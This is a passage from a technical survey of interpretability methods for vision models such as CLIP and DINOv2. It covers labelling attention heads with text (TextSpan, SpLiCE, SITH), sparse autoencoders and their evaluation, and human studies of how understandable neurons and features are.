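Some of the resulting lists for OpenCLIP's ViT-L have an obvious theme. Layers and heads are numbered from 0, so the last four layers are 20 to 23:

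| Layer and head | Some of the first sentences selected | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| 21, 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" | Places |
| 22, 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" | Shapes |
| 22, 7 | "Serene winter wonderland", "Crisp autumn leaves" | Seasons |
| 22, 8 | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" | Letters |
| 23, 10 | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people" | Counting |
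| 20, 5 | "an image of samoa", "Urban nostalgia", "A photo with the letter K" | None apparent |

Heads whose lists have no theme are more common in layer 20 than in layer 22. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may have no coherent role, that the pool of sentences may lack the right one, or that several heads may have a role only in combination.

To check the whole set, they kept only the part of each of the 64 heads' outputs that that head's 60 sentences can express, and replaced everything else in the embedding with averages. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was still 72.77%. The ChatGPT sentences did better than common English words or random vectors at every list length. This shows that the sentences together cover most of what the classifier needs, but not that any one head has the role its list suggests.

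### SpLiCE: rewriting an image embedding as a few words

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) describes a whole image instead of a part of the network. The method turns one image embedding into a short list of words and phrases with positive weights. It chooses them from a fixed vocabulary of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of web captions, after some filtering.

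This first requires correcting for the modality gap, the tendency of image and text embeddings to occupy separate regions of the shared space. In MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of around 0.3 between two images or between two captions, but close to zero between an image and a caption. For vectors of length 1, the average similarity within a large group is roughly the squared length of the group's mean. The mean image embedding therefore has a length of about √0.3 ≈ 0.55, when it would be near 0 if images were spread evenly in all directions. The mean caption embedding has a similar length and is almost at right angles to the mean image embedding.

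Bhalla and colleagues describe CLIP's image and text embeddings as lying in separate cones. A sum of text vectors with positive weights stays inside the text cone, so it can't reproduce an image embedding. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the mean image embedding from the image's embedding and the mean vocabulary embedding from each vocabulary entry's embedding, then scales the results back to length 1.

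Write **z** for the corrected image embedding and C for the matrix whose columns are the corrected vocabulary embeddings. SpLiCE finds the list of weights **w** that solves

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}\ge 0}\ \|C\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{z}\|_2^2+2\lambda\sum_i w_i$$

The first term penalises the difference between the image embedding and its reconstruction from words. The second penalises the total weight, which sets most weights to exactly zero. If the vocabulary vectors were at right angles to one another, each weight would be the word's similarity to the image minus λ, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.25, words with similarities 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 would get weights of 0.35, 0.15 and 0. Real vocabulary vectors overlap, so several words can account for the same part of the image, and the solver has to find all the weights together. The method does not allow negative weights because a word such as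 "tiger" has no clear opposite.

Most descriptions have 5 to 20 entries. The descriptions of ImageNet's photographs of curly-coated retrievers, which are black dogs with curly fur, combine "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

The loss in accuracy depends on the task. With 20 to 35 entries per image, zero-shot accuracy stayed at 96% on STL10 and fell from 67% to 66% on the scenes of SUN397, from 90% to 86% on the objects of Caltech101 and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007. With 512 entries, SpLiCE matched CLIP's 55.2% on ImageNet, but a description of 512 words is too long for a person to take in.

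The reconstructed embeddings are much less faithful than these accuracies suggest. Their cosine similarity to the originals was often no better than with a vocabulary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues believe the missing part is non-semantic "noise", but the accuracy results can't show whether it is noise or visual content that the vocabulary has no words for. Zero-shot classification only measures similarity to text, so a reconstruction from text should do well on it even if it omits visual information that other uses of CLIP depend on.

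### SITH: reading the weights without images

TextSpan's labels depend on the images used to run the model. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, avoid this with SITH, which takes only CLIP's weights and a vocabulary, here from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday concepts. It starts from the matrix W in the formula for **c** above, which determines what a head passes on once attention has chosen the tokens. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple steps:

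$$W=\sum_j \sigma_j\,\mathbf{v}_j\mathbf{u}_j^{\top}$$

Each step measures how much of the direction **u**ⱼ a token contains, multiplies that amount by the strength σⱼ and writes the result along the direction **v**ⱼ. Each head in the ViT-L has 64 such steps. SITH passes each output direction **v**ⱼ through CLIP's final linear map, corrects for the modality gap with a method based on SpLiCE's, and describes the result as a positive combination of a set number of concepts, such as five.

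SITH selects these concepts one at a time, starting with the one most similar to the direction. It scores each later candidate by how closely the candidate matches what the earlier concepts left unexplained, plus a bonus for resembling those concepts. After each choice, SITH recalculates all the weights. Without the bonus, the reconstructions were more accurate but the lists were less coherent. The bonus makes the lists easier to read, but it also makes a coherent list weaker evidence that the direction has a single meaning.

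SITH and TextSpan give similar descriptions of several heads in the same OpenCLIP model. For head 7 in layer 22, TextSpan's list is about seasons, and SITH describes the head's strongest direction with "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". For head 4 in layer 20, TextSpan returned sentences about numbers of people, and SITH returned "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos". This agreement suggests that TextSpan's labels don't just reflect the images it used, although both methods rely on CLIP's own text encoder.

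Gentile and colleagues compared SITH with TextSpan in two tests. In the first, they retrieved the images that best matched each direction from a collection of 12 million and asked a vision-language model to rate how well the description fitted those images. SITH scored consistently high in the last four layers, and they conclude that TextSpan's descriptions are coarser, even with the same vocabulary. The comparison favours SITH to some extent, because a single direction usually has a narrower meaning than a whole head, which contains 64 directions.

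In the second test, they switched off parts whose labels referred to the background and measured accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto matching or mismatching backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 47.9% to 70.6% with SITH and to 68.0% with TextSpan. The TextSpan figure comes from a rerun that set the heads' outputs to zero. Gandelsman and colleagues had reached 72.9% by replacing the outputs with their averages, which requires images. SITH is not clearly more accurate than TextSpan in this test, but it has the advantage of needing no image data.

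### What a fitting label leaves open

All three text-based methods can only return entries from the vocabulary they are given. SpLiCE lost accuracy on ImageNet partly because its one- and two-word entries can't easily express species such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names to the vocabulary improved the results significantly. For TextSpan, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they had noticed in its first answers, such as colours and letters. This made a head that specialises in colour easier to identify than one whose speciality the researchers hadn't thought of. TextSpan also returns a full list of sentences for every head, even one without a coherent role.

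Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, show mathematically that a fixed vocabulary can cause reconstruction errors if it doesn't match the model's real concepts. They also warn that noise can produce components that look interpretable. To test for this, they randomly rotate each image's embedding, which preserves its length but destroys any preferred directions, and check whether the original embeddings are more structured than the rotated ones. CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs clearly were, but its embeddings of white-noise images were not (p = 0.62 and 0.81 on two measures). The photograph embeddings therefore have real structure to describe, though the test doesn't show whether a particular word describes it correctly.

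Correcting for the modality gap by subtracting the means makes the centres of the image and text embeddings coincide, but an image can still vary in ways that no caption expresses. SpLiCE also estimates the mean image embedding from MSCOCO's photographs, so the estimate may fit X-rays or satellite images poorly. TextSpan is less sensitive to the gap when it selects sentences, because adding the same vector to all of a head's outputs does not change how much they vary.

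An accurate label doesn't show that the model uses the labelled part for that purpose. Establishing that requires an intervention. The Waterbirds result comes from one and supports the background labels, but switching off ten random heads also raised worst-group accuracy, to 57.7% in the best of five trials by Gandelsman and colleagues. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) studies a different model, a transformer pretrained only on text and then given images as input, and reports that changing the activation of multimodal neurons can remove concepts from image captions.

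Suppressing directions with apparently relevant labels may have little effect. In another experiment with SITH, Gentile and colleagues suppressed the directions whose descriptions referred to nudity or violence, then searched a mixed collection with unsafe queries. The share of searches that returned the matching safe item in the top ten rose only from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. The relevant information may also travel through other heads, the MLPs or directions with less obvious labels.

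SpLiCE allows a more limited intervention. When Bhalla and colleagues deleted "glasses" and "eyewear" from the descriptions of face photographs, zero-shot accuracy fell from 88% to 69% for detecting glasses, but only from 97% to 96% for gender. The edit changes the reconstructed embedding after CLIP has finished, so it shows what the words in the description contribute, not how CLIP detected the glasses.

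### DINOv2 has no words to compare with

Most steps in these methods don't require text. DINOv2 is also a vision transformer, so researchers can write its class token as a sum over layers, heads and patches and apply singular value decomposition to its attention weights. They can also collect the images that activate a neuron most, as Goh and colleagues did for CLIP. But they can't compare any of the resulting vectors with a sentence, because DINOv2 has no text encoder.

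One way to describe DINOv2's embeddings in words is to fit a map from them to the embeddings of a model that has a text encoder. Bhalla and colleagues cite earlier findings that linear maps between image and text embeddings exist even for models that were trained separately. But the map must be learned from example images, and it can only capture distinctions that the text model also makes. If DINOv2 represents a fine texture that CLIP ignores, the description will either omit the texture or name something that often appears with it.

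## Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far label CLIP's internal parts with phrases chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations (the vectors that one of its layers outputs), and people name the directions afterwards. This requires no text encoder, so SAEs work for DINOv2 as well as CLIP.

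### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Almost a fifth of the CLIP neurons that Goh and colleagues sampled were polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a polysemantic neuron that responds to both cellphones and rulers. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction across many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles.

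A made-up network with two neurons and three features shows how this can work. Let the directions be (0.5, 0.87) for "phone", (0.5, −0.87) for "ruler" and (−1, 0) for "parrot". The first neuron rises by 0.5 for a phone and by 0.5 for a ruler, so it is polysemantic. To find out which features are present, take the dot product of the activation with each direction:

| Objects in the image | Activation | Phone score | Ruler score | Parrot score |
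|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Phone and ruler | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If negative scores count as zero, the scores are correct when only the phone is present. When the phone and ruler are both present, each scores half of what it should, and when all three objects are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time, and an SAE exploits this sparsity.

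### The encoder, TopK selection and the decoder

Suppose a ViT has activations with 768 numbers and the dictionary is ten times as wide. The SAE then has 7,680 features, and it may use, say, 38 of them for any one activation, or about 0.5%. For an activation **x**, it computes

$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\right),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{b}+\sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

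The encoder matrix W_enc turns the 768 numbers into 7,680 scores, after subtracting a learned offset **b**. TopK keeps the 38 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength zᵢ by that feature's direction **d**ᵢ, also called its atom, and adds the results to the offset. Training adjusts the encoder, the atoms and the offset to minimise the reconstruction error:

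$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$$

Without the limit of 38, the SAE could copy every activation perfectly using features no more interpretable than the original neurons. Neither the limit nor the loss measures interpretability, so the features are interpretable only to the extent that the best way to rebuild the activations within the limit matches concepts people recognise.

Some SAEs have no fixed limit on the number of active features. They set only negative scores to zero and add a penalty λΣzᵢ to the loss, like the one SpLiCE applies to its word weights. The penalty also weakens the features that remain active. BatchTopK, which Pach and colleagues use, applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated picture can use more features than a plain one. Their preferred design, the Matryoshka SAE, also requires smaller subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation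 on their own.

A feature that never reaches the top 38 receives no training signal and may stay dead, taking up a place in the dictionary without describing anything. Some published dictionaries have few dead features. Pach and colleagues found that only ten of the 12,288 features in one dictionary were active on fewer than 16 training images. Features that are rarely and weakly active can be a bigger problem. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports a large cluster of them in a CLIP dictionary, many with no recognisable meaning.

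### Scoring whether a feature has one meaning

A monosemantic feature responds to one thing only. Pach and colleagues measure this by checking whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. They scale the feature's activations to run from 0 to 1. Write aₙ for the scaled activation on image n and sₙₘ for the cosine similarity between the DINOv2 embeddings of images n and m. The monosemanticity score is the weighted average

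$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of image pairs instead, but then a rarely active feature could never score close to 1, yet some do. Suppose a feature has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two parrot photographs, 0.1 on a ruler and 0 on everything else. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler, the score is 0.75. With equal activations on the three images, it would be 0.37.

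To check the score against human judgement, the researchers showed 71 online workers 1,000 pairs of image grids. Each grid held the 16 images that most activated one neuron or SAE feature, and the workers chose the grid that looked more focused on the same thing. The majority agreed with the score in about 56% of pairs, close to chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and in over 90% when the difference was largest. This supports the score as a measure of visual similarity, but it doesn't show whether people can tell what a feature means.

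In their main experiment, Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on a large CLIP model's activations for ImageNet photographs. The best ordinary neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored up to 1.00. Average scores were much lower. At CLIP's output, the features of a Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.16 when the dictionary was no wider than the embedding, 0.23 at four times the width and 0.13 at 64 times. The best score rises with width partly because a wider dictionary offers more chances of an extreme score.

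The comparison also puts ordinary neurons at a disadvantage. An ordinary neuron has a nonzero value for nearly every image, so after scaling almost all images receive a sizeable weight, and the score is close to the similarity of two arbitrary images. This would explain why ordinary neurons all score nearly the same, 0.0135 on average with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. When similarity was measured with a smaller CLIP model instead of DINOv2, the relative gap was much narrower, with neurons averaging 0.48 and the features at CLIP's output 0.54 to 0.62.

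More sparsity gives higher scores but worse reconstructions. The table shows one Matryoshka dictionary design, trained with different limits. R² is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

| Features active at a time | R² | Average monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

An SAE with clean features may still leave out a large part of what the model represents.

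### What changes when CLIP is adapted

Lim and colleagues measured how such a loss affects CLIP's predictions. Their PatchSAE has 49,152 features and is applied to every token, including the class token, near the end of a base-size CLIP model. When they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%, so the reconstructions left out something that CLIP uses. When they switched off every feature, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Switching off the features most often active for a class lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number at random.

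They then used PatchSAE to study adaptation, in which developers improve CLIP on a particular task with a few labelled examples. The method they examined, MaPLe, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds learned tokens to the inputs of both encoders. Adapted CLIP might do better because its image encoder detects new features or because the model connects existing features to the right classes. To distinguish the two, Lim and colleagues compared the features most active for each class before and after adaptation on 11 datasets. Three of them show the range:

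| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Top features kept per class | Newly active per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.8 | 0.01 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.9 | 1.7 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.9 | 4.1 |

On flowers, accuracy rose by 32 points with almost no change in the top features. Results were similar on most other datasets, so Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mainly remaps existing features to classes. MaPLe also changes the text encoder, which supplies the class embeddings, so some of this remapping may happen there. The gains were largely confined to the classes used in training. On classes left out of training, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.4% for flowers and from 62.4% to 55.8% for EuroSAT.

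EuroSAT is the exception, with about four newly active features per class, perhaps because satellite images differ most from ordinary web photographs. The study may undercount new features, because its dictionary came from unadapted CLIP and may lack directions that only the adapted model uses. However, Lim and colleagues repeated their tests with SAEs trained on MaPLe's activations and concluded that the dictionary transfers. Results could differ for other kinds of adaptation, especially those that retrain CLIP's weights.

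### Testing whether a feature causes a prediction

Researchers usually name an SAE feature by looking at the images and patches where it is most active, but these patches can mislead in the same way as a heat map. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced the activations of CLIP features back to the input patches that caused them, which often differed from the patches where the features were active. One feature seemed to detect open mouths but also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better label. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) still describes the precise visual meaning of sparse features as hard to establish, and proposes changing a feature and reconstructing the resulting visual change.

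To find out whether the model uses a feature, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, change its strength and run the rest of the model. They first compute the reconstruction error **e** = **x** − **x̂** and add it back after the edit, so that the edit doesn't also remove everything the SAE failed to capture. If they change the strength of feature i from zᵢ to zᵢ′, the edited activation is

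$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+(z_i'-z_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

With no change in strength, **x**′ equals **x** exactly. Any difference in the output therefore comes from moving the activation along one direction.

Stevens and colleagues selected the wing in an image of a blue jay and found a CLIP feature that activated most strongly on images of blue feathers. When they suppressed this feature, a bird classifier on top of CLIP changed its prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. In DINOv2, they suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach scene. A segmentation probe then labelled the sand "earth, ground" or "water", and the labels elsewhere barely changed.

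These results show that editing the directions changes the outputs as expected, but they are selected examples with no average effect size. Many directions can change a prediction if the edit is large enough, so a stronger test would compare each edit with equally large edits to other features.

Pach and colleagues measured the average effect of setting one SAE feature at a time to a high value in the CLIP-based language model LLaVA. They asked LLaVA to describe a plain white image in one word. The word's average similarity to the images that most activated the feature rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, similarity averaged 0.185 for randomly paired images and class names, and 0.283 for correct pairs.

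Stevens and colleagues also compared the features of CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP feature responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responds to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The closest DINOv2 features were not comparable. The one that responded to Brazilian pictures responded most strongly to lamps. Stevens and colleagues attribute the difference to the captions CLIP was trained on, which can connect pictures that look nothing alike. The monosemanticity score may therefore undervalue abstract features. A "Brazil" feature would probably score low because a flag and a beach have little visual similarity.

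### Why two runs give different dictionaries

The lack of a "Brazil" feature in one DINOv2 dictionary doesn't prove that DINOv2 has no such direction, because another training run might have found one. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained each SAE four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They then paired the atoms of two dictionaries so that the average cosine similarity within pairs was as high as possible. For dictionaries with n atoms of length 1, the stability is

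$$\text{Stability}=\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}$$

where π runs over all ways of pairing the atoms. Identical dictionaries score 1 even if their atoms are in a different order.

For a TopK SAE on DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from different runs was only 0.54. Fel and colleagues interpret a value near 0.5 as meaning that roughly half the concepts reappear in a new run. But the average would be the same if every atom had a partner at a cosine of 0.5 and no concept reappeared intact. In one of their examples, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had a similarity of only 0.58 to its closest match in the other. A researcher who names features from a single run can't tell which ones depend on the seed.

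An ordinary SAE can place its atoms anywhere in the activation space, including in directions where no real activation lies. The archetypal SAE restricts them to the convex hull of the data, which means that every atom must be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Since hundreds of millions of activations are too many to average over, Fel and colleagues first summarise them by 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version also lets each atom move a small, limited distance outside the hull. On DINOv2 it compares with the TopK SAE as follows:

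| Measure | TopK SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Stability between runs | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| R² | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy at recovering known objects | 81.4% | 94.5% |
| Dead-feature rate | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Coherence (overlap between atoms) | 0.73 | 0.97 |

For the third row, the researchers made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether each kind of object had a feature that switched on when that object was present. The constraint improved both this result and stability, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

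Part of the gain in stability may simply come from initialisation, because the published pseudocode starts each atom at one of the cluster centres, so runs that share the centres also share a starting point. The constrained dictionary also contains near-duplicate atoms, which make close matches between runs easier to find. A stable SAE can still be wrong, because a method with a consistent bias gives the same wrong features every time. The collage test is therefore important independent evidence, although its objects are much simpler than the contents of ordinary photographs.

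### Which features different tasks use

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, applied the archetypal constraint to a much larger dictionary for DINOv2, with 32,000 features and 8 active per token. It reproduces over 88% of the variation in the activations. They used it to ask which features matter to linear probes for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. Because a probe's score is the dot product of its weights **w** with the activation, it splits into one contribution per feature:

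$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b}+\sum_i z_i\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

A feature's importance is its average strength multiplied by **w** · **d**ᵢ. For example, a feature with an average strength of 0.5 and a dot product of 2 adds 1 to the average score.

Classification uses a wide range of features. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, Fel and colleagues find what they call an "Elsewhere" feature among the three most important. It is active on most of the image except the animal, but disappears when the researchers mask the animal. A heat map of this feature would make the classifier seem to rely on the background, although the feature depends on the animal being present.

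Segmentation relies on a much narrower group of features, and the 50 most important all follow the outlines of objects. To study depth estimation, Fel and colleagues blurred or filtered the images to remove particular cues and observed which features weakened. They found three main groups, which respond to converging lines, to shadows and to changes between sharp and smooth texture. DINOv2 learned these cues without any depth measurements in its training.

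Hundreds of features in the dictionary are active only on register tokens. The ones Fel and colleagues inspected respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and lens effects. Only one feature is exclusive to the class token, and it is active on every image.

Some of the results don't fit the assumption behind SAEs, that activations are sparse sums of nearly independent directions. Three features, which encode whether a token is at the left, right or bottom of the image, are active across the whole dataset. Some atoms, such as those for white and black shirts, point in almost exactly opposite directions. Many others are more alike than random directions would be, but this may be partly due to the archetypal constraint, which also made atoms more alike in the earlier comparison.

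Fel and colleagues propose instead that a token is a sum of weighted averages of a few typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. Attention computes such sums, because each head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds these outputs. If they are right, a concept is a bounded region rather than a direction, and pushing an activation far along an SAE feature could move it out of the region where the feature has its usual meaning.

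### When one concept splits into many features

An SAE encodes each patch separately. In a photograph of a lawn, it may use different features for neighbouring patches of grass, and the feature that best matches "grass" may be inactive on some patches in the middle of the lawn. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) trace this partly to the loss, which is a sum over patches. Shuffling an image's patch activations would change neither the features the SAE selects for each one nor the loss. Training therefore doesn't favour a feature that covers a whole region over several that cover scattered pieces of it.

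In effect, the loss treats patches as independent, but they are not. Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's true neighbours predict its DINOv2 activation better than randomly chosen patches from the same image do. Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits the feature strengths of patch i into a smooth part **s**ᵢ, which neighbouring patches should share, and a local part **r**ᵢ for details such as edges and small objects. It adds this term to the loss, summed over pairs of neighbouring patches:

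$$\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\left(\|\mathbf{s}_i-\mathbf{s}_j\|^2-\|\mathbf{r}_i-\mathbf{r}_j\|^2\right)$$

Here μ sets the strength of the term and wᵢⱼ the weight of each pair. Suppose a smooth feature has strengths 1, 1, 0 and 1 on four patches in a row. The squared differences are 0, 1 and 1, so with weights of 1 the penalty is μ/2 × 2 = μ. Changing the 0 to 1 would reduce it to zero. The term for the local part has the opposite sign, which favours contrast between neighbours, and a separate penalty on the local part's size stops it from growing without limit. The encoder estimates a patch's smooth part from the neighbouring patches alone, then uses the local part to explain what remains.

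On artificial data with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better than a standard SAE in 96% of comparisons on average. The data mixed smooth regions with small local spots, which favours Spatial-SAE because it was designed for that mixture, though the data did not follow its assumptions exactly.

Mencattini and colleagues also trained both kinds of SAE on DINOv2 activations for real images, which are closer to what a user would need. The images were ADE20k scenes, in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. For each class, they picked the single feature that best detected it and compared its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, with that of a linear probe. With TopK selection, the best features reached 57.5% of the probe's score in the standard SAE and 65.4% in Spatial-SAE. Spatial-SAE's features were also more consistent within outlined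 regions, though the new loss term directly encourages this.

Ratings also improved for how well the feature maps covered a concept and how consistent each feature was across images. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave these ratings without being told which method had produced each feature. No people rated the features, and the ratings cover one training run per method.

Spatial-SAE reconstructs its input less accurately than the standard SAE, especially fine spatial detail. Its R² was lower by 0.11 for slow changes across the image and by 0.37 for the fastest. Mencattini and colleagues consider this acceptable because they locate concepts mainly in the slow changes. But object outlines are fast changes, and the segmentation probe in *Into the Rabbit Hull* relied most on outline features. Spatial-SAE may therefore lose the detail that matters for studying how DINOv2 separates one object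 from the next.

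## How well people understand the features

Most scores for SAE features come from formulas or language models. In a few experiments, researchers instead show people examples of what activates a neuron or feature, then test whether those people can predict how it responds to a new image.

### Choosing between two images

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether neurons become easier to understand as models and datasets grow. The study compared nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, an older classifier with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, and including two CLIP models trained on 400 million image-text pairs. It sampled 84 neurons at random from each of the nine.

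For each neuron, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images activated it more, so random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

People were right about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were photographs. No model scored higher than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the ViT scored lower. Synthetic images made by feature visualisation helped people less than photographs did.

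Even 80% accuracy overstates how well people understood the neurons, because the two new images came from the extreme ends of each neuron's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance.

The lack of improvement with scale may also be specific to neurons, which are often polysemantic. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 481 people on two older networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. People understood features from learned dictionaries better than neurons, especially in deeper layers. ResNet50 was also easier to understand than VGG16, but only when the researchers compared dictionary features.

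Using human participants to test every neuron in GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore introduced an automated score that correlates well with the human results. But if the human task is flawed, the score may have the same flaw.

### Right answers without understanding

Participants can pass the two-image test by elimination. If the weakly activating examples all show corn and one of the new images does too, the other image must be the answer, whatever the neuron responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating examples with images ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. Without elimination, people should then have scored 50%, the same as guessing.

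| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy with uninformative examples | 95% confidence interval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% | 26 points |

ResNet-50 had the higher accuracy, but subtracting each model's baseline puts ViT-B/32 ahead. As a share of the possible improvement, the two models are almost tied, with ResNet-50 gaining 23 of a possible 40 points (58%) and ViT-B/32 gaining 26.4 of 46.4 (57%). The control shows that the original three-point gap can't be used to rank these models, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

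### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between images with two tasks that can't be solved by elimination. One measures whether a person can predict where in a new image a feature is active (localizability), and the other measures whether a person can describe what the feature represents (semanticity).

They compared six vision transformers: the small ViT-S and base-size ViT-B, both trained on labelled images, and base-size versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. They trained an SAE on each model's final patch tokens and a linear probe to predict ImageNet classes. For each of 559 images, one from each broad ImageNet category, they selected the three features that contributed most to the probe's prediction. This gave 1,677 trials and between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

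Participants saw a synthetic image of the feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly and a heat map for each photograph. The heat maps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes. They therefore show the regions the feature depends on, which may differ from the patches where it is active.

In the localizability task, participants clicked where they expected the feature in a new image. Let p be the share of pixels whose heat-map value is no higher than the value at the click, and p_μ the share whose value is no higher than the map's mean. The score is

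$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex]0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When a feature depends on a small region, 80% of the pixels might be below the mean. A click at the 90th percentile would then score 0.75, and one at the 40th would score 0.25. If only half the pixels were below the mean, a click at the 90th percentile would score 0.9.

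Colin and colleagues call the score chance-anchored because a click on a pixel of mean value always scores 0.5. But random clicks average 0.5 only if half the pixels are below the mean. In the first example, random clicks would average 0.35, so the score is stricter for features that depend on a small region.

People might also do well by always clicking on the main object, if a model's features tend to be there. The paper reports no control with uninformative examples for this task, so it is unclear how much this strategy helped.

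In the semanticity task, participants wrote a short description of a feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers tested about 300 features per model and computed two scores. Plausibility is the average CLIP similarity between the description and crops around the hottest point of each of the nine photographs. Mismatched descriptions and images average 0.19. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a sentence-embedding language model.

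### Results for six models

After quality checks, 377 participants and about 13,400 responses remained. The table gives medians for localizability, plausibility and agreement, with localizability multiplied by 100:

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
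| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

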